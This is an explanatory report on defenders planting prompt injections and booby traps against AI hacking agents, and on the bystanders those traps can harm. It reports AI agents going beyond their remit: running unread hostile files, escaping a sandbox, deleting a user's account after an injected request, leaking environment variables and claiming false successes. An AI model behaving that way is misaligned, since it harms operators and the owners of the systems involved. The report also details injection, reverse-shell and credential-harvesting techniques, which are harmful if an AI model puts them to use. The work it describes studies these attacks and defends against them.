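# Collateral harm from prompt injections used as a defense against AI hacking agents

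## How planted text can stop a hacking agent, and who else may read it

A prompt injection is text in a web page, file or program output that an AI system treats as an instruction, although the person running the system meant it only as something to read. The term dates from 2022 and has mostly described a way of attacking AI systems. Some defenders now use the same weakness against attackers. Criminals have begun to run break-ins with AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop, reading the results and acting on them. An agent exploring a company's network has to read what it finds there, and the company controls much of that material. Text that a defender plants to affect an unwanted agent is called a counter-injection.

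The idea is about two years old. Heckel (2024), in *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats*, a master's thesis at Cambridge, placed such text in honeypots, which are fake machines that attract intruders. Two months later, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, presented Mantis, a decoy (a fake service or resource meant to attract intruders) that takes over the machine running the agent. By September 2026, at least two security companies, Tracebit and Thinkst, offered customers traps of this general kind. But a counter-injection can work on any agent that reads it, including the many agents run by people who are not criminals.

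### From tool output to action

An agent works in three repeating steps, as Pasquini and colleagues describe it. The model reviews the state of its task and picks an action, such as scanning a server for open ports. The software around the model, its harness, carries the action out. The server's reply then goes back to the model, which picks the next action in the light of it, and the loop runs until the agent reaches its goal or hits a limit on steps or time. In their notation one turn is

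A(obj, envₜ, t) → envₜ₊₁

where A is the agent, obj is its objective, and envₜ is the state at turn t of everything the agent is working on. The defender owns part of that environment. If the defender doctors it, the agent may choose a different action, although nobody has touched the model, the harness or the operator's orders.

Suppose an agent requests a web page containing an HTML comment that says the next step is to fetch and run a certain file. Browsers do not display comments, so a person looking at the page sees nothing odd, but the agent receives the raw text and may run the file. Pasquini and colleagues hide their text this way partly to avoid disturbing human visitors, honest or not. Because the text is hidden, someone supervising a harmless agent may also get no warning of what the agent has just read.

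The planted text is on the defender's server. The model often runs in an AI company's data centre, and somebody with an account at that company pays for each request. The file runs on a third machine, the execution host, where the agent runs its commands. Anyone might own that machine.

Planted text can also stay in the prompt after an agent reads it. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that the prompt of the company's coding agent grows with the conversation, and that one turn can include hundreds of tool calls. Each call's output joins the prompt, according to ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*. A line the agent reads at step five is therefore still there at step fifty, unless the harness has trimmed it. Andy Smith, Tracebit's chief executive, told Wired that agents that take in his company's planted strings "are going to keep refusing", as quoted in The Indian Express'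 *What is context bombing*. Smith sells the product, but the persistence he describes follows from how the loop is built.

### Why the model cannot tell data from orders

The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, addressed the underlying weakness on 8 December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article starts from SQL injection, a well-known older flaw in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which stop the database from interpreting anything entered in the form as a command.

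A language model has no such slot. It receives one stream of text and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve the application. The recruiter's request and the candidate's instruction reach the model in the same form. Developers can train a model to give priority to its operator, mark outside material as data, or scan for suspicious phrases. He says all of these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, and he thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully stop prompt injection.

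The architectural point is solid, but the forecast is one expert's judgement, and he presents it that way. Resistance to injection has improved. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, note that developers increasingly train models and build harnesses to reject injected instructions, and they designed their own traps to work without such instructions. Better resistance makes an agent less likely to obey planted text, but it doesn't give a bystander's agent a way to know that the text was meant for someone else.

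A trap can also work without overriding the agent's orders. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) describes a fake service that greets a visiting agent, offers help with its objective and asks it questions in return. The agent cooperates because that looks like the way to finish its task. Such a plausible lie is harder to filter than a command to ignore earlier instructions. A harmless agent with its own task has the same reason to cooperate.

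The damage an injection can do depends on which tools the agent can use. David C advises developers to assume that anyone who can inject text can use every tool the system can call. He also passes on a rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A coding agent that reads a stranger's files while it can run commands on its user's laptop comes close to giving that stranger a command line there.

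### Four effects, from mildest to worst

A defender can aim for refusal, delay, misdirection or counterstrike, listed here in order of the harm each can do if the wrong party's agent reads the text.

A refusal string is text that stops an agent by setting off safeguards. Developers train commercial models to decline certain dangerous or forbidden subjects, and some providers cut off requests that touch on them, so an agent that reads the string abandons its task. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) gave the method its popular name. An innocent operator loses a session and may be left with a half-finished job, but the failure is visible, and restarting without the string in the prompt should fix it. However, Schneier (2026) observes in *Prompt Injections for Defense* that the method works only on models that have safeguards, and he expects more attackers to run models without them. Thinkst regards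 such strings as a short-term measure for the same reason. If both are right, the agents that still stop will increasingly belong to people using ordinary commercial products for lawful work.

Planted text can delay an agent by keeping it busy. In remarks quoted in Tracebit's newsletter, OpenAI's speakers at the 2026 Black Hat security conference recommended slowing offensive agents with deception, because an agent that cannot tell a usable credential from one that triggers an alarm has to spend effort finding out. A tarpit goes further and traps the agent in work that never ends. Pasquini and colleagues built one as a fake file system in which every folder contains more folders, with long listings that increase the amount of text the model must process.

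The bill can grow faster than the number of steps. If every listing adds 2,000 tokens and the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model each time, a hundred listings add 200,000 tokens to the prompt, but the model has processed about 10 million by the end (2,000 × 100 × 101 ÷ 2). Discounts for repeated text reduce the bill, and the model's maximum prompt length eventually limits its growth, but the trap can't check who is paying. Ordinary assistants can run up such bills too. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) built a malicious add-on that makes OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, use up tokens over many turns. They used an add-on rather than text on a server, so their work doesn't show how often a defender's tarpit would have this effect.

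Misdirection feeds the agent false information. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay with Context Bombs*, from October 2026, includes a fake security report that labels real targets as canaries, which are decoys that raise an alert when read or used, so that an agent will avoid those targets. I rank misdirection above delay for collateral harm, though some may not, because nothing appears to have gone wrong. The cost of a tarpit shows up on an invoice, but a false report can pass through an agent into a document that people trust and stay there after the agent has shut down.

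A counterstrike makes the agent run the defender's code on its execution host. Typically the code opens a remote connection, which gives the defender whatever access the agent had. Pasquini and colleagues write that a defender might then gather intelligence, seize the machine, or use it to enter the network behind it. Because the agent runs the code blindly, they add, the defender could use any other program instead. Thinkst reports getting agents to download and run code using only a fake enrolment step. If the machine belongs to an innocent party, the defender has broken into it. In their 2026 paper, Pasquini and colleagues say that such traps are not generally applicable because they can count as hack-back, which means entering or damaging a suspected attacker's system in response to an attack. Counterstrikes also threaten careful criminals least. According to the 2024 paper, a savvy attacker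 may run the agent in a heavily restricted environment where hostile code achieves little.

The ranking compares the worst harm each effect can do, and the order can be different in particular cases. A refusal halfway through repairing a hospital's database may do far more harm than a counterstrike on an empty, disposable machine.

### Three groups at risk

Authorized testers are the people most likely to encounter a counter-injection, because their job is to behave like intruders. Suppose a bank hires a firm to test its defences, and the bank's security team has planted a decoy without telling the firm. The firm's agent finds the decoy, reads the text inside, and stops, or reports that a vulnerable server is a fake. Software does not identify an authorized tester, because criminals can use the same tools, and the decoy has no access to the contract that gives the tester permission. *ARTEX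 Honeypots* (David, 2026), for example, describes ARTEX, an open-source agent for penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission to find their weaknesses) that criminals also use.

The second group is ordinary users' assistants, including a company's own office tools and the coding agents that developers run. Thinkst advises customers to leave what it calls breadcrumbs, small files on an open file share or internal wiki that point towards the trap, and says that agents that find one tend to investigate. An assistant could come across the same file while searching that wiki for a server's address at an employee's request. This agent is benign, meaning that it acts with permission or for an ordinary lawful purpose.

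Owners of hijacked machines never chose to run an agent. Attackers have long worked from other people's computers. Heckel describes how Conficker, a piece of malware that appeared around 2008, joined Windows machines into a huge network under its creators' control. A fix was available, but nearly a third of vulnerable systems were still unpatched. If an attacker takes over a small shop's web server to run a hacking agent, a counterstrike that works perfectly still hits the shop's server. The shop is a hijacked intermediary, a third party whose machine, model endpoint or account an attacker uses without consent. Attackers look for model endpoints too, and *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes a honeypot for measuring attacks on language-model servers that their owners have left exposed to the internet. If an agent uses such a server and gets caught in a tarpit, the owner pays for the computation.

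The formal models behind the traps leave these people out. Both papers by Pasquini and his colleagues model a contest between an attacker and a defender, and the 2024 paper defines a counterstrike as compromising "the attacker's system". Its experiments ran in isolated environments, which was responsible but also excluded everyone a deployed trap might hit by mistake.

### Two questions for every case

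Who can read the text depends first on where the defender puts it. Anyone's agent can read a public web page, but a string in a company's password store reaches only agents that have broken in or that the company has let in. A trigger condition, meaning what an agent must do before it receives the counter-injection, narrows the audience further. Pasquini and colleagues hold their text back until a visitor has exploited the decoy, and treat the exploit as a sign of malicious intent. That screens out most office assistants, but it doesn't protect authorized testers, whose agents also exploit systems.

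A refusal or a tarpit affects whoever runs the task and whoever pays for the model, while a counterstrike affects the owner of the execution host. The defender chooses the effect when designing the trap, but usually can't find out who these people are. In the setting that Pasquini and colleagues (2026) study, the defender sees only the requests and commands that arrive at the target, not the attacker's model or machine. Their method can often infer which model and harness are behind an attack, but that doesn't tell the defender whose computer the agent is running on.

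## Mantis, a decoy that takes over the machine running the agent

Pasquini and colleagues released Mantis as open-source software in late 2024, and researchers still compare newer traps against it. A defender installs it alongside the real services on a machine. It is designed for cases where the defender doesn't know which model the attacker uses, what the attacker wants, or which flaw in the machine the agent will find, and where the attacker starts with only the machine's network address. Because the defender can't fix an unknown flaw in advance, Mantis tries to draw the agent towards something the defender controls.

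### Lure, trigger and payload

The lure is a decoy service with an obvious weakness, and the team tested two. One is a file server using FTP (File Transfer Protocol) that lets anyone log in with the username "anonymous". The other is a web login page that a visitor can bypass with SQL injection, and it shows a database error from the start as a hint. Both weaknesses are common in capture-the-flag contests, where players break into practice machines to retrieve a secret string called the flag. The authors argue that models learned much of what they know about hacking from these contests, so agents tend to attack such targets first.

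Mantis can strengthen the lure by altering the banner, the line that identifies a service's software to anyone who connects. The defender adds a hidden remark that the service has a particular flaw. The remark contains no command, and the authors doubt in a footnote that it counts as a prompt injection, but it still steers the agent.

Mantis delivers its main counter-injection only after the agent has exploited the decoy. On the FTP server, a successful anonymous login is enough. Mantis adds the planted text to the login reply and tries again if the agent later lists or downloads files. On the web page, an agent that bypasses the login finds the text on the page behind it, and an agent that copies the database finds only that text in it. Pasquini and colleagues waited for an exploit because they treated it as a sign of malice and because it commits the agent to its line of attack. They found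 it easier to manipulate agents that had already made some progress.

When the decoy signals an exploit, a second component, the injection manager, writes a message congratulating the agent on having almost compromised the target and giving one more step to finish. This worked better than the familiar order to ignore all previous instructions, because it fits what the agent is already trying to do. The manager picks the opening at random from a handwritten pool, which makes the text harder to predict, and keeps the message brief because some FTP clients expect only short replies.

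### What the payload makes the agent do

In a counterstrike, the extra step opens a reverse shell, the remote connection to the defender. Ordering the agent to do this directly was unreliable because models can easily recognise such a command as malicious and refuse it. The team therefore put the command in a file on a small web server and told the agent to download and run the file, which it does without reading it first.

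Mantis meanwhile waits for the connection. When one arrives, it runs a test command to check that the shell works. If the command succeeds, the authors count the hack-back as complete. They suggest that in real use a human defender could then take over, or an automated control server could seize the machine. The test command confirms that the defender has access but doesn't identify the machine's owner. If anyone checks who owns it, they do so after the break-in.

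The tarpit runs none of the defender's code on the agent's machine. The planted text sends the agent to a second FTP server, which holds the endless fake file system. The server gives folders names that suggest backups, passwords or certificates, and repeats the hidden encouragement to keep looking in each listing. Mantis uses FTP because it offers few commands, while an agent with a full command line might search the whole tree at once. In the paper's tests, no agent turned back.

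The first attempt to raise the attacker's costs used large files of random text, but it was unreliable because an agent had to leave the FTP session to read a file and sometimes went on to another task. Returning thousands of folders in each listing worked better. The cost depended heavily on the harness. The attacker paid most with an agent that put the results of recent steps back into every prompt, less with one that summarised them, and least with one that simply cut off long text. The same tarpit would cost an innocent operator more if the agent keeps a long history. According to the paper, a defender could instead waste other resources by having the agent scan imaginary machines or crack meaningless passwords. That would use up the bandwidth or processor time of the execution host, whoever owns it.

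### The 2024 experiments

The team tested Mantis against the three open agents it could find. PentestGPT advised a human tester on what to try next, so the team added a module that turns the advice into commands and runs them, and called the result PentestGPTAuto. AutoPenAgent already worked without a human. HackingBuddyGPT was set up to gain higher privileges on a machine it had already entered, so the team extended it to attack from outside. The main tests ran all three agents with GPT-4o, and also ran PentestGPTAuto and AutoPenAgent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

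The targets were three practice machines that HackTheBox, a training site for penetration testers, rates as very easy. Dancing is a Windows machine with a badly protected file share, Redeemer has a misconfigured database, and Synced runs a file-copying service that accepts anonymous users. Easy targets make the defender's job harder, since the agent may break in before it touches the decoy. They were also the only machines the agents could break into. With no defence in place, the best agent failed all five attempts on each of two more advanced machines.

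The team ran each setup ten times, with at most 30 rounds per run. The attacker won by capturing the flag. The defender won only if the attacker failed and the planted text also worked, meaning that the counterstrike opened a working shell or the agent was still in the tarpit when the rounds ran out. Some runs therefore had no winner. The table shows the combined results from the three machines for GPT-4o, the only model that all three agents used.

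| Agent (30 runs per cell) | Attacker captures flag, no defence | Counterstrike works, FTP decoy | Counterstrike works, web decoy | Tarpit works, FTP decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPTAuto | 28 | 30 | 28 | 27 |
| AutoPenAgent | 28 | 30 | 25 | 28 |
| HackingBuddyGPT | 25 | 28 | 27 | 29 |

Pasquini and colleagues report that, across all the main setups, the defender achieved its aim in about 95.4% of runs and the attacker's success rate fell below 3%. The counterstrike worked in 148 of 150 runs with the FTP decoy across both models. The web decoy failed more often because agents garbled the SQL injection, gave up and moved on to a real service, so they never received the planted text.

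### What newer work has found

Newer models resist fixed traps much better. In *AgentSnare*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted 13 lures around 15 web applications with known vulnerabilities. The lures came from Mantis and similar work and included prompt injections and instructions to run code. Four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had three attempts at each application. Of the 60 combinations of model and application, they succeeded in 29 without any defence and 29 with all 13 lures in place.

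Judging by their logs, the agents ignored six lures because these didn't match what they were trying at the time, dropped five others after one or two quick checks, and passed over the last two because they had better evidence about the real target. The team planted all the lures in advance, whereas Mantis delivers its text at the moment an exploit succeeds. The experiment therefore shows that scattered text has lost its effect, but it doesn't retest Mantis's timing.

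In *Say Shibboleth*, Mantis's inventors, Pasquini and colleagues, now call injection generally unreliable against leading models. They put a published injection template on a fake server, asking agents built on five current models to state which model they ran on. In 30 runs, none named its model correctly. In the 21 runs that the team could analyse for suspicion, every agent recognised the text as an injection while it was still attacking, and 12 then called the machine a honeypot or trap because of it. The template is cruder than Mantis's text and asked for a name rather than for code to run, so the result casts doubt on the method but doesn't measure how well Mantis works.

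Prompt injection still works for an attacker who can keep trying. In tests reported in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a strong model rewrote its injections over many attempts. The most resistant target, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget. A decoy gets far fewer tries, and it doesn't know which model the visiting agent runs on. The Mantis paper proposed identifying the model first and then tailoring the injection to it. *Say Shibboleth* reports identifying models with about 90% accuracy, which makes the plan more practical than it was in 2024, although the team hasn't tested the two steps together.

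A counterstrike may not need an injection. In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) audited 12 open-source hacking agents from the position of someone who controls the target. They set up the target so that running their code looked like progress on the agent's task, and this worked almost every time, even with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They could run code where the agent runs its commands with all 12 agents, and they reached the operator's own machine with 10, although most of these tools confine commands to a container meant to protect that machine from hostile code. The 2024 paper predicted that heavy sandboxing would weaken a counterstrike, but the containers in these tools mostly failed to do so.

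The audit also matters for honest users of the same tools, because the team could often alter a tool so that the team's access survived the clean-up between jobs. A testing firm that triggered such a trap while working for one client might carry the defender's access into its work for the next. The team released its techniques as a defensive system called BlackSea, so any defender can now try them.

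Better decoys can do harm without taking over the machine running the agent. AgentSnare's own system generates a fake server as the agent explores it. In tests, no model broke into any real target, and 648 of the agents' 724 claims of success were based on evidence from the decoy. An authorized tester would report those claims to the client as findings and miss flaws that the same agents had exploited when the defence was absent.

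Attackers who know about decoys can try to avoid them. Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, found that an attacking agent can skip machines it suspects are decoys and use its budget on real ones. *Say Shibboleth* cites an agent called Rouxii that spotted open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed the clues to look for, against 19% without the list. But AgentSnare's decoy worked even against Rouxii. An ordinary assistant has no list of clues in its prompt, so simple decoys may come to fool honest agents more often than well-prepared hostile ones.

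### Whether an exploit proves malice

Mantis decides when to act by the same logic as an ordinary honeypot. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) states the usual premise that a honeypot has no legitimate use, so any interaction with it is "definitionally adversarial". The paper's software adds fake tools, with names that suggest administrator powers, to the list of tools that a company's own AI agent can see. It treats any call to one as proof that outside text has hijacked the agent. A mistake there causes little more than a false alarm. If Mantis makes the same mistake in counterstrike mode, the defender breaks into a stranger's computer.

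The trigger screens out most office assistants but not authorized testers, and the rule for updating odds shows how much that matters:

odds(criminal : tester, after the exploit) = odds(criminal : tester, before) × P(exploit | criminal) ÷ P(exploit | tester)

Hired testers' agents and criminals' agents both look for the weakest service and attack it, so they are about equally likely to exploit the decoy, and an exploit does little to distinguish them. Suppose four hired testing teams and two criminals exploit a company's decoy in one year. Four of the six counterstrikes then hit the company's own contractors, even if the trigger screens out everyone else. The experiments illustrate the problem, because their strongest "attacker" was based on PentestGPT, a tool for assisting penetration testers.

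A defender can lower the risk by warning the testers or exempting their network addresses. Pasquini and colleagues describe neither step, and both would help only with testers the defender knows about. A tester who mistypes an address and lands on another company's decoy would still trigger it.

The FTP trigger is even weaker evidence of hostile intent. The authors call an anonymous login a misconfiguration, and in a hacking contest it usually is. On the wider internet, organisations have for decades offered files to the public this way, with "anonymous" as the agreed username. An agent sent to fetch a dataset might try that login without exploiting anything, and a researcher counting open servers would do it on purpose. Public FTP is rarer than it used to be, and an unadvertised decoy may get few such visitors, though the authors give no estimate. But FTP was also the more effective decoy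 in their tests, so a defender who chooses by the published success rates will pick the trigger that is the weakest evidence of intent.

Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, set a stricter condition for counterattacking. They put their decoy at a web address that no normal use of the site leads to. Because a first visit may be only reconnaissance, the decoy first returns mild deceptions. It counterattacks only if the agent keeps probing with increasingly specific attempts. The counterattack is a request for the agent's API key, the credential that identifies and bills a model's user, made as though the exploit required it. The request succeeded in 9 of 48 runs (18.8%), all with two of the eight agents. Some models recognized the deception and refused, and one tool kept its key out of the agent's reach.

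This condition would spare an agent that logs in once to fetch a file. It would protect authorized testers less, since a thorough tester also persists. The authors plan to measure interference with legitimate users in later work.

### Hidden from people, visible to agents

Mantis wraps its text in HTML comments and also uses a control code that makes characters invisible in a terminal. Hiding the text protects human visitors, as Pasquini and colleagues intended, and helps keep a human attacker from noticing the trap. But it protects only people who look at the screen themselves, because an agent receives the text along with the control code. The researchers saw no sign that the code changed the agent's behaviour.

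An honest person who uses an agent therefore gets the instruction without the protection, and their best hope is that the model notices the injection. In the *Say Shibboleth* tests, agents that recognised the injection told their operators, and one recommended flagging the trap in the final report, the kind of warning an authorized tester would need. Those agents ran on current models, whereas the models in the 2024 tests mostly obeyed.

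The hidden remark in the banner reaches more agents than the main payload because it has no trigger condition. A web server sends its header with every reply, so any agent that requests the page and reads the header sees the claim that the server has a flaw. This includes search crawlers and assistants making an inventory of the company's servers. The remark doesn't open a shell, but an assistant could list the supposed flaw in the inventory as an urgent vulnerability, and someone would have to find out that the server is a decoy.

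The remark can also lead a harmless agent to set off the trigger. Suppose a company's security assistant reads that a server is open to SQL injection and tries the flaw to confirm it before alerting anyone. Mantis then counts the assistant as an attacker because of an action that the defender's own text prompted. No published test shows how often this would happen. But the remark is meant to make agents more likely to attempt the exploit, and the more it succeeds, the less an attempt shows about what the agent's operator wanted.

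AgentSnare raises a similar question. It advertises its decoy in page comments, response headers, and the robots.txt and sitemap files that websites publish for search-engine crawlers. Penetration testers' agents, its intended targets, routinely check these places, but any other visitor to the website can read them too.

### What nobody tested, and what worried the authors

The experiments did not test Mantis on benign agents. Every run began with an order to compromise the target, so the 95% figure measures only how often the trap caught an attacker. Finding out how often it would catch benign agents would take a second experiment, to count how many file-fetching assistants, crawlers and inventory tools set off a payload when they visit the same decoys.

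The tests also left out attackers who work from someone else's machine. The team ran its agents in its own isolated virtual machines, so the machine running the agent always belonged to the simulated attacker, and getting a shell on it always counted as a success. If a criminal had launched the same agent from a hijacked web server, breaking into that server would still have counted as a success for the defender. A defender who then used the server to go further would enter the server owner's network, not the attacker's.

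Pasquini and colleagues write that hacking back raises ethical and legal concerns that limit where anyone can use it, and that they confined it to controlled experiments to prevent legal problems and unintended consequences. They present the tarpit as the more general option partly because of these concerns. They still published code that supports both modes, with Telnet and SSH decoys in addition to the two in their main tests. Their concerns are about hacking back in general, and they don't discuss what a defender should do if the captured machine belongs to someone other than the attacker.

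They expected attackers to adapt by telling agents to avoid known decoys or by filtering out known phrases. But they argue that criminals would often have to go back to having a person supervise each agent, which would make attacks slower and more expensive. Authorized testers would need the same supervision, at the same expense, to work safely around such traps.

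## ArtexPot and other traps for penetration-testing agents

Before a penetration test, the owner of the systems and the testers sign an agreement that lists which systems the testers may attack (the scope) and which methods they may use (the rules of engagement). The testers exploit some of the weaknesses they find to show that the flaws are real, then report them so the owner can fix them. Until they deliver the report, the testers do nearly the same things as a criminal attacker.

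Security teams and criminals can use the same software. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX in July 2026 for security teams to use on systems they own or have permission to assess. The operator enters a target and a goal. One model breaks the goal into objectives it can verify, planner and worker agents carry out the attack, and a reporter agent writes up the stages with steps for reproducing them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. A criminal who runs ARTEX gets the same write-up that a client would pay for.

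Many criminals use ARTEX. The FBI warned on 13 November 2026 that attackers had used it since at least August. The incidents include the theft of about 67,000 people's personal information from South Korean financial institutions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. ARTEX's author had by then withdrawn the code, saying that it was only for authorized testing, but other people had already made more than 12,000 copies, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

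A defender who finds ARTEX in the logs has good reason to worry but can't tell from them who is using it. Microsoft's researchers, quoted in Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), say it uses common testing tools and no new techniques. Its bursts of requests and rapid retries are easy to spot, but they identify only the software. Knowing which AI model it runs on doesn't help much either. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose DeepSeek's Flash models because these are capable, cheap and have no obvious guardrails when the work looks like penetration testing. An honest tester could choose them for the same reasons.

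In November 2026, WorkOS, which provides software for developers, confirmed that a security researcher's ARTEX agent had broken into an internal sales application. According to WorkOS, the agent got out of its isolated environment while the researcher was running benchmark tests. WorkOS later began using ARTEX to test its own internet-facing systems, so a trap there that reacted to ARTEX would now catch the company's own testers.

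Testers who use AI agents should expect to meet decoys. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports 59 runs of ARTEX in Amazon's cloud. Every run touched a canary, most within five minutes. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, presented by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky at the 2025 USENIX Security conference, proposes planting text that misleads, exposes or stalls an agent by exploiting weaknesses such as a model's limited memory. The paper discusses neutralising malicious agents, but the accompanying tool is described as a defence against "LLM-powered penetration testing agents".

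### Seven decoys for ARTEX

NebuSec, a San Francisco security company, released ArtexPot as open-source software on 28 November 2026. Its GitHub tagline is "Honeypots that hack the hacking agent back". According to David, NebuSec began by tracing how material from a target reaches the software around the model in ARTEX 0.3.15. In that version, the control program, the worker agents and all their commands shared one container with full administrator rights and unrestricted outgoing connections. Any code running in the container could also reach the operator's key for the language model, the database password and the key that signs logins to the ARTEX console, which were all stored there.

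The seven decoys fall into three classes. One exploits a flaw in git-dumper, a standard tool for rebuilding a software project from files that a website exposes by mistake. When the agent finds such files and runs git-dumper, a hostile configuration file runs NebuSec's code during the rebuild. Three decoys hide code in files that agents routinely open. Two of these use pickle, a Python format for saving data that can also run code when a program loads it, and the third uses a compiled file whose contents differ from the harmless source code beside it. The last three offer working credentials to an agent that runs a helper program or software kit that appears to come from a vendor. According to NebuSec, the agent recognised the risk of running the program and ran it anyway because the reward was real.

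NebuSec tested unmodified copies of ARTEX with DeepSeek and GPT-5.6, three times per model on each of the first six decoys, and started every run in a fresh container. It counted a run as a success only if it received a connection back and then completed four tasks with code it wrote after the connection opened, including running a 1.5 MB program. The table gives NebuSec's results as The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports them. David gives the same figures for the decoys and the prompt injections.

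| What NebuSec tried | Times its code or instructions ran |
|---|---|
| First six decoys | 33 of 36 runs |
| Seventh decoy, added later | 8 of 8 runs |
| Direct prompt injections | 0 of 8 |
| Command injections (input meant to slip into ARTEX's own commands) | 0 of 17 |

The fastest success took 27 seconds, and most took less than three minutes. These are a company's results for its own product, on one version of one tool, in scenarios it chose. The two models also had different tasks, so the figures can't show which is safer. NebuSec built the seventh decoy from what it learned in the first 36 runs, and that decoy's perfect score shows how effective a trap can be when a defender tunes it after studying an agent. The 33 successes are still hard to explain as luck, and a tester who ran that version with its default settings was exposed to the same weaknesses.

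### Traps that give the agent no orders

The agent downloaded seven of the eight planted instructions and followed none. The traps that worked did not use prompt injection, so ArtexPot does not meet the definition of a counter-injection. Strictly, it is not a counterstrike either, but it has the same effect because the defender's code runs on the execution host.

Eight failures are too few to show that ARTEX is immune. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, all eight would fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, which is below 5% only when p is above about 31%. The failures do fit the finding in Pasquini and colleagues' *Say Shibboleth* that current models recognised a standard injection.

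Models that resist prompt injection give little protection against the first two classes of decoy, because a program the agent trusts runs the hostile code without the model having to follow any injected instructions. The operator may also get no warning, because a booby-trapped backup may appear to the agent to load normally.

These traps can also affect people who don't use AI. A human tester who ran git-dumper on the decoy by hand would presumably run the same code. NebuSec told the tool's maintainer about the flaw on 28 November, the day it published its write-up, so users probably had no fixed version to install when the trap came out.

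The traps harm fewer bystanders than planted text, though, because reading the page does no harm. An office assistant can safely list a backup's filename, and nothing happens until someone rebuilds the project, loads the file or runs the helper. The few bystanders who take one of those steps face the most severe of the four effects.

NebuSec limited its own public honeypot to collecting basic information and disconnecting, without keeping a shell open. The company also warns that unauthorized hacking back is illegal in many jurisdictions. But a defender who downloads the code can remove the honeypot's limits, and the agent's operator would not know which version the agent had encountered.

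### Planted text that looks like ordinary work

A test published on the same day as ArtexPot did get planted text to work. Joensen (2026), in *ARTEX, go hack yourself*, pointed ARTEX, running on the model GLM-5.3, at the website of his employer, the Danish consultancy Baldur Security. He put what looked like a developer's leaked key on the front page, with a note about a script that would decrypt it. ARTEX fetched and read the script but refused to run it, and its reasoning raised the possibility of a trap. Joensen then changed the server so that it returned misleading error messages on the first few visits and hostile code only later. This time the agent tried the procedure, which gave Joensen a shell in its container.

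This was one documented run with one model, after a failed first attempt, so it is weak evidence of how often the trick succeeds. It does show that an agent that refuses at first may later comply if the server can keep answering. Joensen's bait also had no trigger condition, so any agent that read the source of the front page received it, including one a customer might use to check its suppliers for leaked keys. An agent asked only to summarise the page would have had no reason to fetch the script.

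Direct instructions worked much better in an earlier study. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) attacked an open framework for security agents, also called Cybersecurity AI (CAI). Their server first answered with ordinary technical details, then sent a page that described an encoded command as a vulnerability. In under 20 seconds, the agent announced that it had found a flaw, decoded the command and prepared to run it. The researchers intervened before the command ran. CAI had wrapped the page in markers meant to make the model treat it as data, and the researchers think the model took the markers as a sign that the page was trustworthy.

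All 14 variants of the attack succeeded against unprotected agents. One made the agent send its environment variables, which often contain passwords and keys, to the server. According to the paper, someone operating a single honeypot could collect keys from many security teams this way.

They then built a four-layer defense and report that it stopped every attack, added less than 12 milliseconds of delay and raised false alarms in under 0.1% of cases. The same team designed the attacks and the defense, so the result is weak evidence of how well the defense would work against an opponent who sees it and adapts. A layer that searches a server's reply for instructions would also find none in ArtexPot's booby-trapped backups.

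Prompt injections phrased as polite requests can succeed where commands fail. In 2026 one tester worked through practice labs from PortSwigger, a company that makes web-testing software, in which an AI scanner reviews a website while logged in as a user. Comments that posed as system commands failed, and the scanner reported them as attacks. But when a comment read as if the user wanted to close the account, the scanner deleted the account and listed the deletion in its report as a flaw in the website. The labs used throwaway accounts, but a real client would have lost an account and received a false finding.

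### Fake login pages

A tester's agent often carries working passwords, because a client who wants the inside of an application tested has to provide accounts. *Counteroffensive AI*, the abstract of a talk for the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, explains how a trap could collect them. Many companies use single sign-on, where an application redirects users to a separate login service that verifies their identity. An agent has to follow the redirect to test such an application, even when it leads to another company's domain, and a plausible fake login service is hard to tell from the real one.

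The speakers built one tool that imitates common login services and another that scatters references to them through support tickets, forum posts and user profiles. When an agent tries a password, the fake service can reply that the password has expired or ask for a second code, to get the agent to hand over more. Each link carries an identifier that connects captured credentials to the site where the agent found the link. The abstract describes a scenario in which someone plants these references on 10,000 sites once and collects credentials for months as companies order AI-run tests.

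The abstract reports no measurements, and it describes a tool for attackers, who have no need to avoid harming bystanders. But a defender could plant the same fake login to catch intruders who use stolen passwords, and it would also record the passwords of an authorized tester. If the defender is the client, the damage is small, because the client issued those passwords. If a stranger runs the trap, the client has to assume that someone else can now log in.

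The speakers reject the usual safeguards. A list of approved login services leaves out the client's unusual ones, instructions in the prompt don't help the agent verify a domain, and human confirmation defeats the purpose of an autonomous test. The last objection is weaker, because a client may well accept an occasional pause to protect its passwords. The speakers also advise companies to create accounts only for the test and change the credentials as soon as it ends. That doesn't prevent a capture, but it limits how long a captured password works.

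### What a struck tester can lose

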